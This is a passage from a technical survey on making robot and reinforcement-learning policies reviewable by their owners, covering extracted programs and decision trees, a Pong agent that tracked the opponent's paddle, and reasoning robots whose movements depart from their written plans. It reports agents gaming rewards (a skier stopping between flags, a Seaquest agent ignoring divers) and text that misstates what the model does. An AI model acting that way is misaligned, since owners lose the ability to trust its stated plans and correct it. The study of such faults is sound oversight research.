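Some of Athalye and colleagues' simulated burgers take thirty steps, so that length is not extreme. For Spot, they report how often the plans were correct, not how often the robot finished the job. A robot that planned correctly two times in three, and then had to carry out ten steps with a 97% chance of success on each, would finish about half of its jobs.

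Loops give a robot more chances to make perception errors. To carry out "move every red mug" on a table with ten objects, the robot has to judge the colour and type of each one. If each of the 20 judgements is independently right 97% of the time, all of them are right in only 54% of runs.

In practice, failures are not independent. If most drops involve one slippery mug, runs without that mug will succeed more often than the table shows, and the overall success rate could be as high as 97%. But if the robot puts a mug down slightly crooked, the mug is harder to grasp next time, so a success rate measured one skill at a time can be too optimistic.

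Retrying helps a great deal if the robot detects the failure. If each attempt at a step succeeds 97% of the time and the robot retries every failed step once, a ten-step program would succeed 99% of the time. If the robot detected only 80% of its failures, the program would succeed 93% of the time. Detecting failures depends on predicates such as `holding(mug)`, so a poor detector also makes the skills less reliable. In Athalye and colleagues' system, the prompt names the skill that has just run and has the model state what changes to expect before it describes the current scene. This improved accuracy overall, but it could also make the model more likely to report a failed grasp as successful.

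A skill can also run without fault and still do something its name doesn't suggest. In the simulated coffee task, a skill called `PourSomeLiquid` pours until the cup is full. Someone who wanted half a cup could approve a program containing it, and the robot would fill the cup every time. Testing would not reveal the problem and a retry would not help, because a full cup counts as success for this skill. The name `WipeAndContinueHoldingEraser` is clumsy, but it shows that the robot's hand is still occupied afterwards, which a tidier name such as `wipe` would hide.

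The owner can see that a grasp failed when the mug is on the floor, but may not notice that a skill is misnamed until a task depends on the difference between its name and what it does. Changing the order or the conditions in the program won't correct this error. Someone has to rename the skill, rewrite it or add another version, such as one that stops pouring at half a cup.

### What a simulated run leaves out

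Simulation often hides both kinds of error. Somebody has entered each object's colour into the simulator, and if it passes those colours straight to the program, a simulated run shows what would happen with perfect detectors. Adding a red candle to the scene would expose a wrong condition in the program, but not a detector called `is_red` that responds to mugs.

Even a simulation that uses images may not match real conditions. In their simulated burger and coffee tasks, Athalye and colleagues wrote each object's name onto the picture before showing it to the model. They found this critical for identifying the objects, but did not do it on the real robot, a Spot. The demonstrations for Spot were photographs taken from a person's viewpoint, with the hand in view, but Spot's cameras can't see its own hand. The researchers therefore excluded any invented predicate that mentioned the hand, and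 supplied `Holding` and `HandEmpty` themselves.

Movement also differs between simulation and the real world. The soccer attacker that LDIPS synthesised scored far less often on a real robot than in simulation with the same program, so rereading the program would not have explained the drop. To catch such problems, the owner needs to see the robot's detectors run on images of the room where it will work, and its skills run on the objects it will handle.

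### What a reviewer could see

An interface could show, next to each predicate, pictures of objects that the detector accepts and rejects. A page of red mugs labelled "red" would reassure the owner whichever of the three detectors was running, and people checking specifications already tend to stop at the first case that works. Pictures of the blue mug and the red candle would help the owner tell the detectors apart. Choosing pictures at random would often miss such objects. If one object in 20 distinguishes the detectors, a random set of 20 pictures will contain none about 36% of the time.

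Software could pick better pictures by training several sets of detectors and showing the pictures on which they disagree. The overview reports that asking people to label the concepts about which such a group is most uncertain fixes shortcuts with fewer labels than standard methods need. This is evidence that disagreement identifies the right pictures, but it doesn't show that an owner would notice a detector's mistake in them. There seems to be no published experiment on this with robot programs. A simple experiment would give two groups the same program with a faulty `is_red`, show only one group the pictures, and count how many people in each group object to the program.

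For a skill, the equivalent would be a short video of the real robot performing it, with a list of what the skill changes and how often it worked on which objects. An owner who saw `PourSomeLiquid` fill a cup to the brim would not need to read its code.

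## Programs extracted from neural policies: evidence from interpretable reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, such as points in a game. The result is usually a neural policy.

Two methods from 2018 became the model for turning such policies into programs. Both learn from demonstrations, but the demonstrator is a neural network instead of a person. This is a large advantage because software can run the network in any scene, any number of times, and record what it does with a red candle, whereas a person demonstrates a task only once or twice. The drawback is that the person reading the program never demonstrated the task, and the network may have learned something nobody intended.

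### Searching for a program with a network as guide

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted programs that drive a simulated racing car. The car has 29 sensors, and the program sets the steering and acceleration. An engineer supplies a sketch that lets the program switch between standard controllers. Each controller compares a sensor reading with a target and corrects the gap, based on the gap's current size, recent total and rate of change. The software has to find the switching conditions and all the numerical values.

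The method, neurally directed program search, works like this:

1. Train a network to drive by reinforcement learning.
2. Record one lap of its driving, with the sensor readings and the network's actions.
3. Generate programs that fit the sketch and tune their numbers to imitate the network. Start from the one that earns the most reward in simulation.
4. Let the program drive a lap, and record what the network would have done at each moment.
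5. Try programs with a similar structure, and keep the one closest to the network on everything recorded so far.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops rising.

"Closest" means the smallest total difference between the two sets of actions:

distance = sum over recorded situations h of |program(h) − network(h)|

Step 4 is there because a slightly inaccurate program soon gets into situations that the network never meets, such as heading for a wall. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a race. The search also failed without the sketch, so its success depended partly on the engineer who wrote the sketch.

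One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. In plainer notation, it amounts to this:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    steer the engine speed towards 0.44
else:
    steer the engine speed towards 0.40
```

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. The edges of the track are at −1 and 1 on this scale, so the condition covers a thousandth of the track's width and the car will seldom meet it. A reader would probably conclude from the program that the car speeds up in the middle of the road. On the easier of the two training tracks, a program with no conditions was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap, so a reviewer could easily spend time on a line that hardly affects the driving.

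The program's form makes automatic proofs possible. For example, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed barely changes over six readings, the acceleration command cannot jump by more than a fixed amount. They did not test whether people could read the programs, which they describe as readable "by construction". They consider interpretability hard to demonstrate by experiment.

### Extracting a decision tree

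A decision tree is a nested set of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, so it translates directly into "if" and "else". Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains such a tree to imitate a network. *MAVIPER* (2022) later adapted it to several agents acting at once. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it visits.
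2. Label each state with the action the network would choose, and add it to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. It measures how costly a mistake could be as follows:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

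V(s) is the network's expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it takes action a first. In the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, a player's movement hardly matters while the ball is far away, so the weight is small. The weight is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. With these weights, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while ordinary imitation needed 7,967.

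Even the smaller tree contains 384 tests, more than most people would read carefully. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could verify. They tried this on a simplified one-player Pong, in which the paddle must keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in test runs, but an automatic solver then found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

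The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses in this model of the game. Each check took less than five seconds.

### Later methods

LEAPS, which Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns programs without a neural policy to imitate. It first trains a network to convert programs into points in a numerical space and back, so that programs with similar behaviour lie close together. It then searches this space for the point whose program earns the most reward.

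*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes INTERPRETER, a tool that extracts a tree from a neural policy in a few minutes, limits its size and rewrites it in Python. The tool discards quantities that never change during the task. Its trees can also test the difference between two quantities, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball. These tests greatly improved performance on Atari video games, where trees that could test only one quantity at a time never came close to matching the network, even with many nodes.

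### Running the program or reading it as a summary

When an extracted program replaces the network, people can change the agent's behavior by editing the program. According to the manual for the submarine game Seaquest, players should rescue divers, but the game's reward comes from killing enemies. The network learned to fight and left the divers underwater, and the program that INTERPRETER extracted from it did the same. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program to send the submarine up when it had a diver to save. The edited program rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

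If the network stays in control, the program is only a summary, and its value depends on how closely it matches what the network does. The usual measure is fidelity:

fidelity = visited states where both choose the same action ÷ all visited states

If a program with 98% fidelity had an independent 2% chance of disagreeing with the neural policy at each step, it would have only about a 13% chance of matching the policy throughout a 100-step run (0.98 to the hundredth power). Raising that chance to 90% would require a fidelity of about 99.9%.

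Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they all occur in the few scenes that contain a red candle. Most runs would then match throughout, but the summary would be wrong about red candles every time. A reviewer would learn more from a list of the scenes where the program and the network disagree than from the percentage.

Disagreements also differ in how much they matter. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial example, which amounts to a corridor. The best policy is to walk left and turn down at one particular spot, where there is a reward. There is a slightly smaller reward at the right-hand end. If a run lasts 300 steps and the main reward is worth 300, the policies compare as follows:

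| Policy | Agreement with the best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99.7% | 0 |
| Always go right | 0.3% | more than 299 |

The policy "always go left" makes only one mistake, but that mistake takes it past the turn. VIPER's weights are meant to prevent this kind of error.

A program that always agrees with the policy may still not give the real reason for an action. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER on a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulated field. The rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program applied the same amounts every time, but its conditions are different. One tests whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another subtracts grain weight from the amount of nitrogen.

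LDIPS rules out physically meaningless formulas like these by checking units. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible quantities, but a farmer reading it would struggle to work out the three dates. In a field with different nitrogen levels, the program might also fertilise on different days from the expert.

### Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

The best-known success of reading an extracted policy is reported in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). The paper's agents play Pong and other Atari games and make decisions in stages. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER turns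 that network into a decision tree.

Delfosse and colleagues looked at the path through the tree at one moment in a game of Pong. The agent was basing its move on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignoring the ball.

This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

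To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary neural agents that learned from the screen image and had no readable tree. The image-trained agents' scores could have dropped partly because an invisible paddle makes the screen look unfamiliar. But Kohler and colleagues report that many policies also fail when the opponent stays visible and stops moving after it returns the ball.

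Importance maps, the usual tool for inspecting such networks, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. Here they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent trying to hit the ball past its opponent. The maps show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not what the network uses it for.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent, and its average score in the normal game was 17.5 out of 21, compared with 17.2 before. Kohler and colleagues managed the correction without retraining. One of the six conditions in their Pong program tests the opponent's height:

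```
if ball_x <= 0.05:
    if enemy_y <= 0.25: LEFT
    else: RIGHT
```

With the opponent's height replaced by the ball's, the program played the normal game as well as before and no longer failed when the opponent stopped moving.

A fidelity score would probably not have exposed the mistake. The ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so the summary "follow the ball" would match nearly every action of a network that follows the opponent. As with the red mugs, telling the two explanations apart requires an unusual scene, in this case one where the opponent doesn't move.

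Some other corrections were less direct. In a skiing game, the agents weren't learning to pass between the flags, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the flags. The agent then learned to stop between two flags and stay there. A second reward, for speed, got it moving again. Changing a reward can again lead an agent to learn behavior people didn't want, whereas the effect of changing one condition in a program is easier to predict.

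### Would anyone else have noticed?

The researchers who noticed the Pong problem had built the agent and chosen its vocabulary, and they knew enough to investigate how the opponent moves. They describe the problem as previously unknown, although Pong had been a standard test for reinforcement learning for about a decade. This is evidence that a readable policy can help experts find a fault that high scores and importance maps conceal. But it is a single case, and we can't infer from it how many faults the same experts overlooked in other trees.

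An untrained reader could see the opponent's height in the program's text, but might assume that the program uses it to aim its shots, since good players watch their opponents. The program also wins, which makes the line look less suspicious. The names don't help either, because `LEFT` moves the paddle down and `RIGHT` moves it up. Given how readily people approved faulty specifications in the first capture-the-flag experiment, many would probably accept this line too.

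Kohler and colleagues came close to testing this by asking 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare INTERPRETER's Pong policy with policies from three other methods. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could tell which properties mattered, how well they could follow the way it used those properties, how much they trusted it and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER's policy scored highest on all four.

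But the form included the instruction "You do not have to carefully read them", and participants did not have to find a fault to answer any of the rating questions. If they saw the Pong program printed in the paper, they gave the highest trust rating to a policy that partly follows the wrong paddle. Asking the same 19 people what was wrong with the program would have been more informative.

### Measuring readability without readers

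Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use automatic substitutes. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose the LINT score, which is based on the idea that a readable program should survive translation into ordinary language and back. One language model describes the program without jargon or line-by-line instructions, and another checks that the description follows these rules. A further model then writes a new program from the description alone. The score is the average similarity in behaviour between each program and its reconstruction:

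LINT = average over all programs of B(original, reconstruction)

B can be the share of states in which both programs choose the same action, which is the same formula as fidelity. The system makes five reconstructions of each program and counts the best one.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score by adding useless lines to 20 programs that play a strategy game. All the models were GPT-4.

| Measure of similarity | Original programs | 10 useless lines | 23 useless lines |
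|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |

The scores fall as the programs get more cluttered, as they should. But the baseline for the action scores is 73.3%, which is how often a program picked at random from the same set chose the same action as the original. With 23 useless lines, the reconstructions matched the originals' actions no more often than a random program did.

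A high LINT score means that a language model can describe what a program does, but a person might still not notice that the program does the wrong thing. "Move according to the height of the opponent's paddle" is easy to describe and easy to turn back into code, so the faulty Pong program could score perfectly. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may know more about a subject than the program's intended readers, and they consider user studies the gold standard. The score also depends on which model produces it. GPT-4 could not reconstruct any of ten deliberately obscure C programs. A current model might reconstruct some of them, but they would be no easier for people to read.

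In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use even simpler substitutes for human effort. They start from the idea that people understand a policy if they can simulate it in their heads, which could mean working out a single action or reading the whole policy. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the first kind of effort, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the second. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python with each calculation spelled out, so that none benefits from fast library routines.

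They applied this to about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees were easier to simulate than networks when judged by time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. A computer follows only one path through a tree to choose an action, but someone who wants to understand the whole policy has to read every branch.

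These results agree with earlier studies of human readers, and Kohler and colleagues take that agreement as support for their measures. But neither measure accounts for what the quantities in a program mean. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's fixes the Pong program without changing its run time, and would barely affect its size. For a reviewer looking for misinferred intent, which quantity the program uses matters more than how long the program is.

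### Asking people to predict the next action

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) did include a study with people. Its method extends an earlier one, SILVER, which worked only for simple tasks with two possible actions. A neural network first compresses the game screen into 16 numbers, called features. The software calculates how much each feature contributes to the network's choices and uses this to find situations on the border between two actions. It then records the network's choice in each situation and fits a small tree or formula to the results. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the method produces 36 border points for each network.

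Participants saw situations from the games and used the extracted policy to work out by hand what the agent would do. They also watched pairs of clips, one with the original policy in control and one with the extracted policy, and rated their trust in each agent on a five-point scale. Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach substantially improves people's understanding.

Predicting an action is a better test than rating readability, because a prediction can be wrong. But a person can follow a tree correctly without knowing what the agent is doing. One of the trees for Ms. Pac-Man checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729. Anyone who can compare numbers will reach the right action, but they won't know whether the agent is chasing a ghost or running away from one. The study of plan editing showed that trust ratings are also a weak substitute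 for finding errors.

### What readability costs in performance

Researchers often assume that a readable policy must perform worse than a neural one. The results are more mixed than that:

| Task | Neural policy | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|
| Car racing, easier track | 54 seconds per lap | 62 seconds |
| Car racing, harder track | 1 min 50 s per lap | 2 min 39 s |
| Car racing, four new tracks | Crashed on all four | Finished all four |
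| Pong, with VIPER | 21 points out of 21 | 21 points, with 769 nodes |
| Simulated running robot, with VIPER | 4,189 points | 4,014 points, with 9,757 nodes |
| Eight Atari games, with INTERPRETER | Baseline | Equal or better on six, with 64 nodes |
| Simulated walking and hopping robots, with INTERPRETER | Baseline | Failed to control either |

The racing program was slower than the network on the training tracks but handled changes much better. When its two most important sensors failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21. Verma and colleagues suggest that the sketch helped by restricting the program to well-behaved controllers, which also made its steering much smoother. If so, the benefit comes from the restrictions an engineer chose, and a badly chosen sketch might have the opposite effect.

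The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues found that no type of policy offered the best compromise on every task. The best compromise was a small neural network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for Pong, where the larger, less readable policies did worse. No policy reached the target score in Seaquest, where each state consists of 180 quantities. In general, the number of quantities in a state best predicted how simple a good policy could be.

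The neural policy can also be weak, so a short program that matches it is not necessarily good at the task. The neural agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the game Seaquest averaged about 840 points, compared with 20,182 for a human player.

The programs also relied on inputs that a robot would not have. In the Atari experiments, software read the objects' positions from the game's memory, which avoids most of the perception errors a camera would introduce. Engineers also chose the relations that the programs could use. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the ready-made relations, the tree-based agents got worse on six of nine games, but the neural agents got noticeably worse on only one. A neural network can work out distances and speeds itself, but someone has to supply them to a short program.

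The performance lost by using a readable program therefore depends on the task. If a few well-chosen quantities determine the right action, a short program can match a network and may cope better with new conditions. For tasks like balancing on two legs, short programs fail. A very large tree may recover the performance, as with the running robot, but no owner will read 9,757 nodes. Deciding which mugs to move depends on a few properties of each object, whereas closing a gripper around a mug involves continuous adjustments that are closer to balancing. It makes sense to use a readable program for the decision and a network for the grasp, as RoboScribe does.

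## Plans and code that a model writes while it acts

Many recent robots act on text that they write during the task. Some write a plan in words and then move. Others write code, run it, look at the result and write more. A plan in words may have little influence on how the arm moves. Code controls the arm, but a minute after starting, the robot may no longer be using the program that its owner approved.

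### How a reasoning VLA works

A reasoning VLA is a VLA that writes out intermediate steps before it produces movements, much as a language model may write out its working before it answers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, made one by further training π0, an existing VLA. They needed demonstrations with written steps, so they had Google's model Gemini watch a video of each demonstration, divide it into steps and describe each in a sentence. They then checked the descriptions by hand. The trained network works like this:

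1. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, such as "Put both the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket".
2. It produces a marker that switches it to writing. It writes the whole plan, what it has done so far and the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
3. It produces another marker that switches it to moving. It then chooses movements from the latest images, the current step and the original instruction.
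4. When it produces the writing marker again, it updates the plan and continues.

As in π0.5 and Hi Robot, the images give the movements a route around the written step.

Training does little to prevent the network from choosing its movements from the picture without using the written step. It penalises the network for writing a different step from the one in the recording and for moving differently from the demonstrator, but neither penalty depends on whether the movement achieves the written step. Suppose that whenever the table was arranged a certain way in training, the demonstrator picked up the red mug and the description was "pick up the red mug". A network that used only the picture would do as well in training as one that used only the sentence. The demonstrations fit both networks, just as the original mug demonstration fits three programs.

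### Correct plans that the arm does not carry out

Wu and colleagues tested their network on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On the ten long tasks they had trained it for, its written plans were always correct. Most failures happened because the arm's movements did not follow the plan. For example, the network could write that it needed to pick up the soup, but then make the arm grasp the cream cheese. A person approving each step in these runs would have found no errors in the text.

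The remedy in *Do What You Say*, called SEAL, leaves the network as it is and filters its movements:

1. After the network writes a step, SEAL has it produce ten different sequences of movements for that step.
2. SEAL runs each sequence in a simulator until the network is ready to write again.
3. GPT-4o looks at a picture from the start of the task, the simulated final picture and the written step, and judges whether the robot has achieved the step.
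4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this filter, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs on the familiar tasks, a gain of 8%. On new combinations of familiar steps, such as putting two items in the basket that had never gone in together, SEAL beat the other methods by up to 15%. Changing the camera's viewpoint and the background reduced its success rate to 45%, still more than 17% ahead of the next best method. (These gains appear to be percentage points.)

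In these tests, SEAL could try each movement in a copy of the simulated scene, so its predictions were close to perfect. A real robot would have to use a learned model or a reconstruction of the room, so its predictions would sometimes be wrong.

SEAL also depends on the network producing at least one good sequence and on GPT-4o recognising it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each sequence has a 20% chance of carrying out the step. Ten independent attempts would include a good one 89% of the time. But if GPT-4o accepted every good sequence and 10% of the bad ones, only about 71% of the accepted sequences would be good (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)). If each sequence had a 90% chance of success, the figure would be about 99%. The filter is therefore least reliable when the network is weak, which is when filtering matters most. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact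 between the gripper and an object, and scenes where one object hides another.

With SEAL, a reviewer can predict more reliably from the written step what the robot will achieve. The step also has more control over the arm, because changing it would change which movements GPT-4o accepts. However, GPT-4o is shown only the start and end of the sequence, so it would accept one in which the robot carried a mug over the laptop on its way to the shelf.

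An owner could also look at the simulated pictures, which show the result of the movements the robot is about to make. The sentence may have had no effect on those movements. An owner might also find it easier to reject a picture with a candle on the shelf than a sentence with a missing condition, though Wu and colleagues did not test this on people.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Written steps can improve a robot's performance without describing how it chooses its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the robot's decisions, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. For example, learning to write about the road might make a driving model better at recognising hazards, even if it never uses the words to decide how to steer.

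Foutter and colleagues looked for a link between the quality of reasoning and the quality of driving in Alpamayo, a family of driving models. They compared a version trained to imitate recorded driving with a later version that had also gone through reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator saw the camera image and what each version had written, then judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then measured how far each version's planned path was from the recorded path.

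If the text determined the path, better text should go with a better path, and to some extent it did. The later version's sideways error fell most reliably where its text was better than the earlier version's. But its path was also often better where neither text fitted the scene, and even where the earlier version's text was better.

Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right. Some of the groups they compared must have been small, since there were only 200 scenes in all. The extra training could also have improved the steering directly, without making the text irrelevant to it.

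### Checking that the text and the action agree

The driving model that Foutter and colleagues trained themselves writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision such as "yield" or "turn right". Finally, it plans a path. They checked whether these parts agreed with one another in about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each pair agreed, for three ways of training the model:

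| What has to agree | Imitation only | Also rewarded for an accurate path | Also rewarded for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Description and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Justification and decision | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Decision and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| All five pairs | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

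The justification nearly always matched the decision, but the path matched the decision much less often. Likewise, the robot arm's text was sound, but its movement departed from the text. Even the model rewarded for agreement planned a path that contradicted its decision in more than one scene in six, and its paths were slightly less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for accuracy.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made these judgements. On a sample of 100 texts, it agreed with the majority of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The reward for agreement came from Pinocchio, a smaller model that Foutter and colleagues had trained on Gemini's judgements, so the test is somewhat biased towards the last column.

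A faithful plan should pass this check. If the text determines the action and each part follows sensibly from the one before, the text and the action will agree. Foutter and colleagues prove a version of this. A mismatch is therefore a warning, although the plan could still be faithful. For example, the words "pick up the soup" might have directed the arm correctly, but the network might have mistaken the cream cheese for the soup.

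Agreement doesn't prove that the text determined the action, because both could come from the camera image. Imagine two robots facing a red mug, with a blue plate further away. Robot A writes a step and reaches for whatever object the step names. Robot B always reaches for the nearest object, and a separate part of its network writes a sentence about the nearest object. Their records would be identical until someone edited the text:

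| Written step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red mug", as the robot wrote it | takes the mug | takes the mug |
| "Pick up the blue plate", after an edit | takes the plate | takes the mug |

Robot B would get a perfect score for agreement, and its owner's corrections would have no effect.

### Changing the plan to see whether the action changes

The edit in the last row is an intervention test. The tester keeps the image the same, replaces the written step and watches what the robot does. Over many trials, the result is a number:

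influence of the step = P(takes the plate | step names the plate) − P(takes the plate | step names the mug)

The influence is 1 for Robot A and 0 for Robot B, and it could be anywhere in between for a real network. If it were 0.6, and the robot never took the plate without being told to, correcting "mug" to "plate" would work six times in ten.

Foutter and colleagues define a stricter test. In their ideal model, each part of the text depends only on the part before it, and the path depends only on the final decision. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the original action. Taken literally, this is too strict for a working robot, because a car needs to see the bend to steer around it, and "pick up the red mug" doesn't specify where the mug is. A more practical standard would let the image determine how the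 robot moves, as long as the text determines its goal.

They consider such interventions generally impractical to train on directly, so they reward agreement instead. One of the methods they compare it with does include swapped reasoning in its training reward. With that method, all five pairs agreed in 43.9% of scenes, almost the same as the 43.4% for a reward based on the path alone. Agreement is the wrong measure for judging this method, though, because it could have increased the influence of the text without making the text and the path agree more often.

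In their other test, Gemini added hazards such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to images of 66 driving scenes, and then judged whether each model's text and path responded appropriately. In one scene with a cyclist, the model rewarded only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The recent model Alpamayo-1.5 planned to yield but steered without braking.

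The model rewarded for agreement did best. Its text and path both responded to the hazard 1.6 times as often as those of Alpamayo-1.5, which the published percentages suggest means five scenes compared with three. Its text responded in about 12 of the 66 scenes and its path in about 21. If the two were unrelated, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance (12 × 21 ÷ 66), so five is little evidence of a connection. In most of the scenes where the planned path avoided the danger, a reader could not have learned the reason from the text.

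Adding a hazard also can't show whether the text controls the path, since the hazard is visible to both parts of the network. That requires changing the text alone, which should be easier with a robot arm than with a car. A tester could put a mug and a plate on a table, replace the written step in half of the trials and count how often the arm picks up each object.

### Coding agents that rewrite a controller between attempts

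When a robot runs code that a model writes, the intervention test has a predictable result. Changing "mug" to "plate" in the code changes what the robot looks for, as long as the detectors work. The code is hard to review because it keeps changing.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the robot's entire controller after each attempt. The coding agent, Claude Code, receives pictures and a record of the attempt, along with the current Python code. It identifies the main cause of failure, chooses the single most useful change and writes a new version. In simulation, the system solved a lifting task after three calls to the model.

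A second task was to put a cola can in a bin. The first version of the code searched for a silver can and found nothing, because the can appears red in the simulated camera's images. The second version averaged the positions of all the red pixels. A small red marker on the bin shifted this average to one side, so the arm went the wrong way. The third version searched for the largest red region, and it succeeded in all 20 further runs.

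Someone reading the third version could see that the robot would go for a large red candle instead of the can, which is the same kind of mistake as "move every red object". But an owner who had read and approved only the first version, which looked for silver, would not know about this mistake.

The agent wrote 20 versions of its code for stacking one cube on another, and the last one succeeded 91% of the time. After six rewrites that didn't help, it found a wrong sign in a formula for converting pixels into positions, which had misplaced the cubes by 5 to 8 centimetres. The fix was little more than changing a minus to a plus. A reviewer would easily spot that change, but few owners would know which sign was right.

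Kumar also set limits that apply to every version of the code. If new code doesn't compile or lacks a required function, the system goes back to the last version that worked. It caps the size of each movement, and if the code raises an error during a run, the arm stays still for that step. These limits don't restrict which object the arm moves.

### Coding agents that write new code within a task

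In *EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several programs during a single task. On each turn it writes a short explanation followed by Python code, the robot runs the code, and the model uses the result to write the next piece. The code can call only two built-in operations. One returns camera images and the state of the robot, and the other makes one small movement, which the model specifies with seven numbers. Here is an invented example:

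```
for i in range(12):
    env.action([0, 0, -0.4, 0, 0, 0, -1])
env.observation()
```

This code lowers the open gripper in 12 small steps and then takes a picture. It controls the arm completely, but it doesn't show whether a mug or a candle is underneath. To find out, the owner would have to read the explanation, which has the same weakness as a VLA's written plan. The explanation might describe reaching for the mug while the numbers in the code take the gripper to the candle.

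Dai and colleagues trained a fairly small model to write programs while it acts. It first learned from a stronger model's successful runs, then from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. On 100 simulated test runs, success rose from 14% after the first stage to 84% after the second. The median number of calls to the model per run fell from 36 to 11, because the model learned to do more with each program. An owner who had to approve every program would still face about 11 approvals for one short task.

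A program can also fail halfway. The system doesn't undo movements the robot made before the error, so the next program starts from a situation that neither the model nor the owner planned for. If the first program stops after lifting a mug, the owner has to judge whether the second one will work starting with the mug in the air.

### Edits to shared code

Some agents build a library of skills that many programs use. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2026), a language model maintains one library for 180 simulated tasks and six kinds of robot. After every 150 runs, the model looks at what went wrong and proposes edits.

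Editing a shared skill can change what a program does even when the program's own text stays the same. Suppose `is_red` misses a red mug that looks orange in the evening light, and a model widens the range of colours that count as red. The program "move every red mug" now works in the evening, but "put every red fruit in the bowl", which the owner approved months ago, now collects oranges as well. In the library, an estimated 81% to 96% of runs, depending on the set of tasks, use the skill `move_to`, so a bad edit to it could affect most of them.

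Wang and colleagues guard against this with a test. For each test case c, they compare the success rate before and after the edit:

change(c) = success rate with the edit − success rate without it

An edit is kept only if it improves at least one case and worsens none, or if success stays the same and the robot needs fewer steps. Across three agent models, about 40% of the proposed edits were kept.

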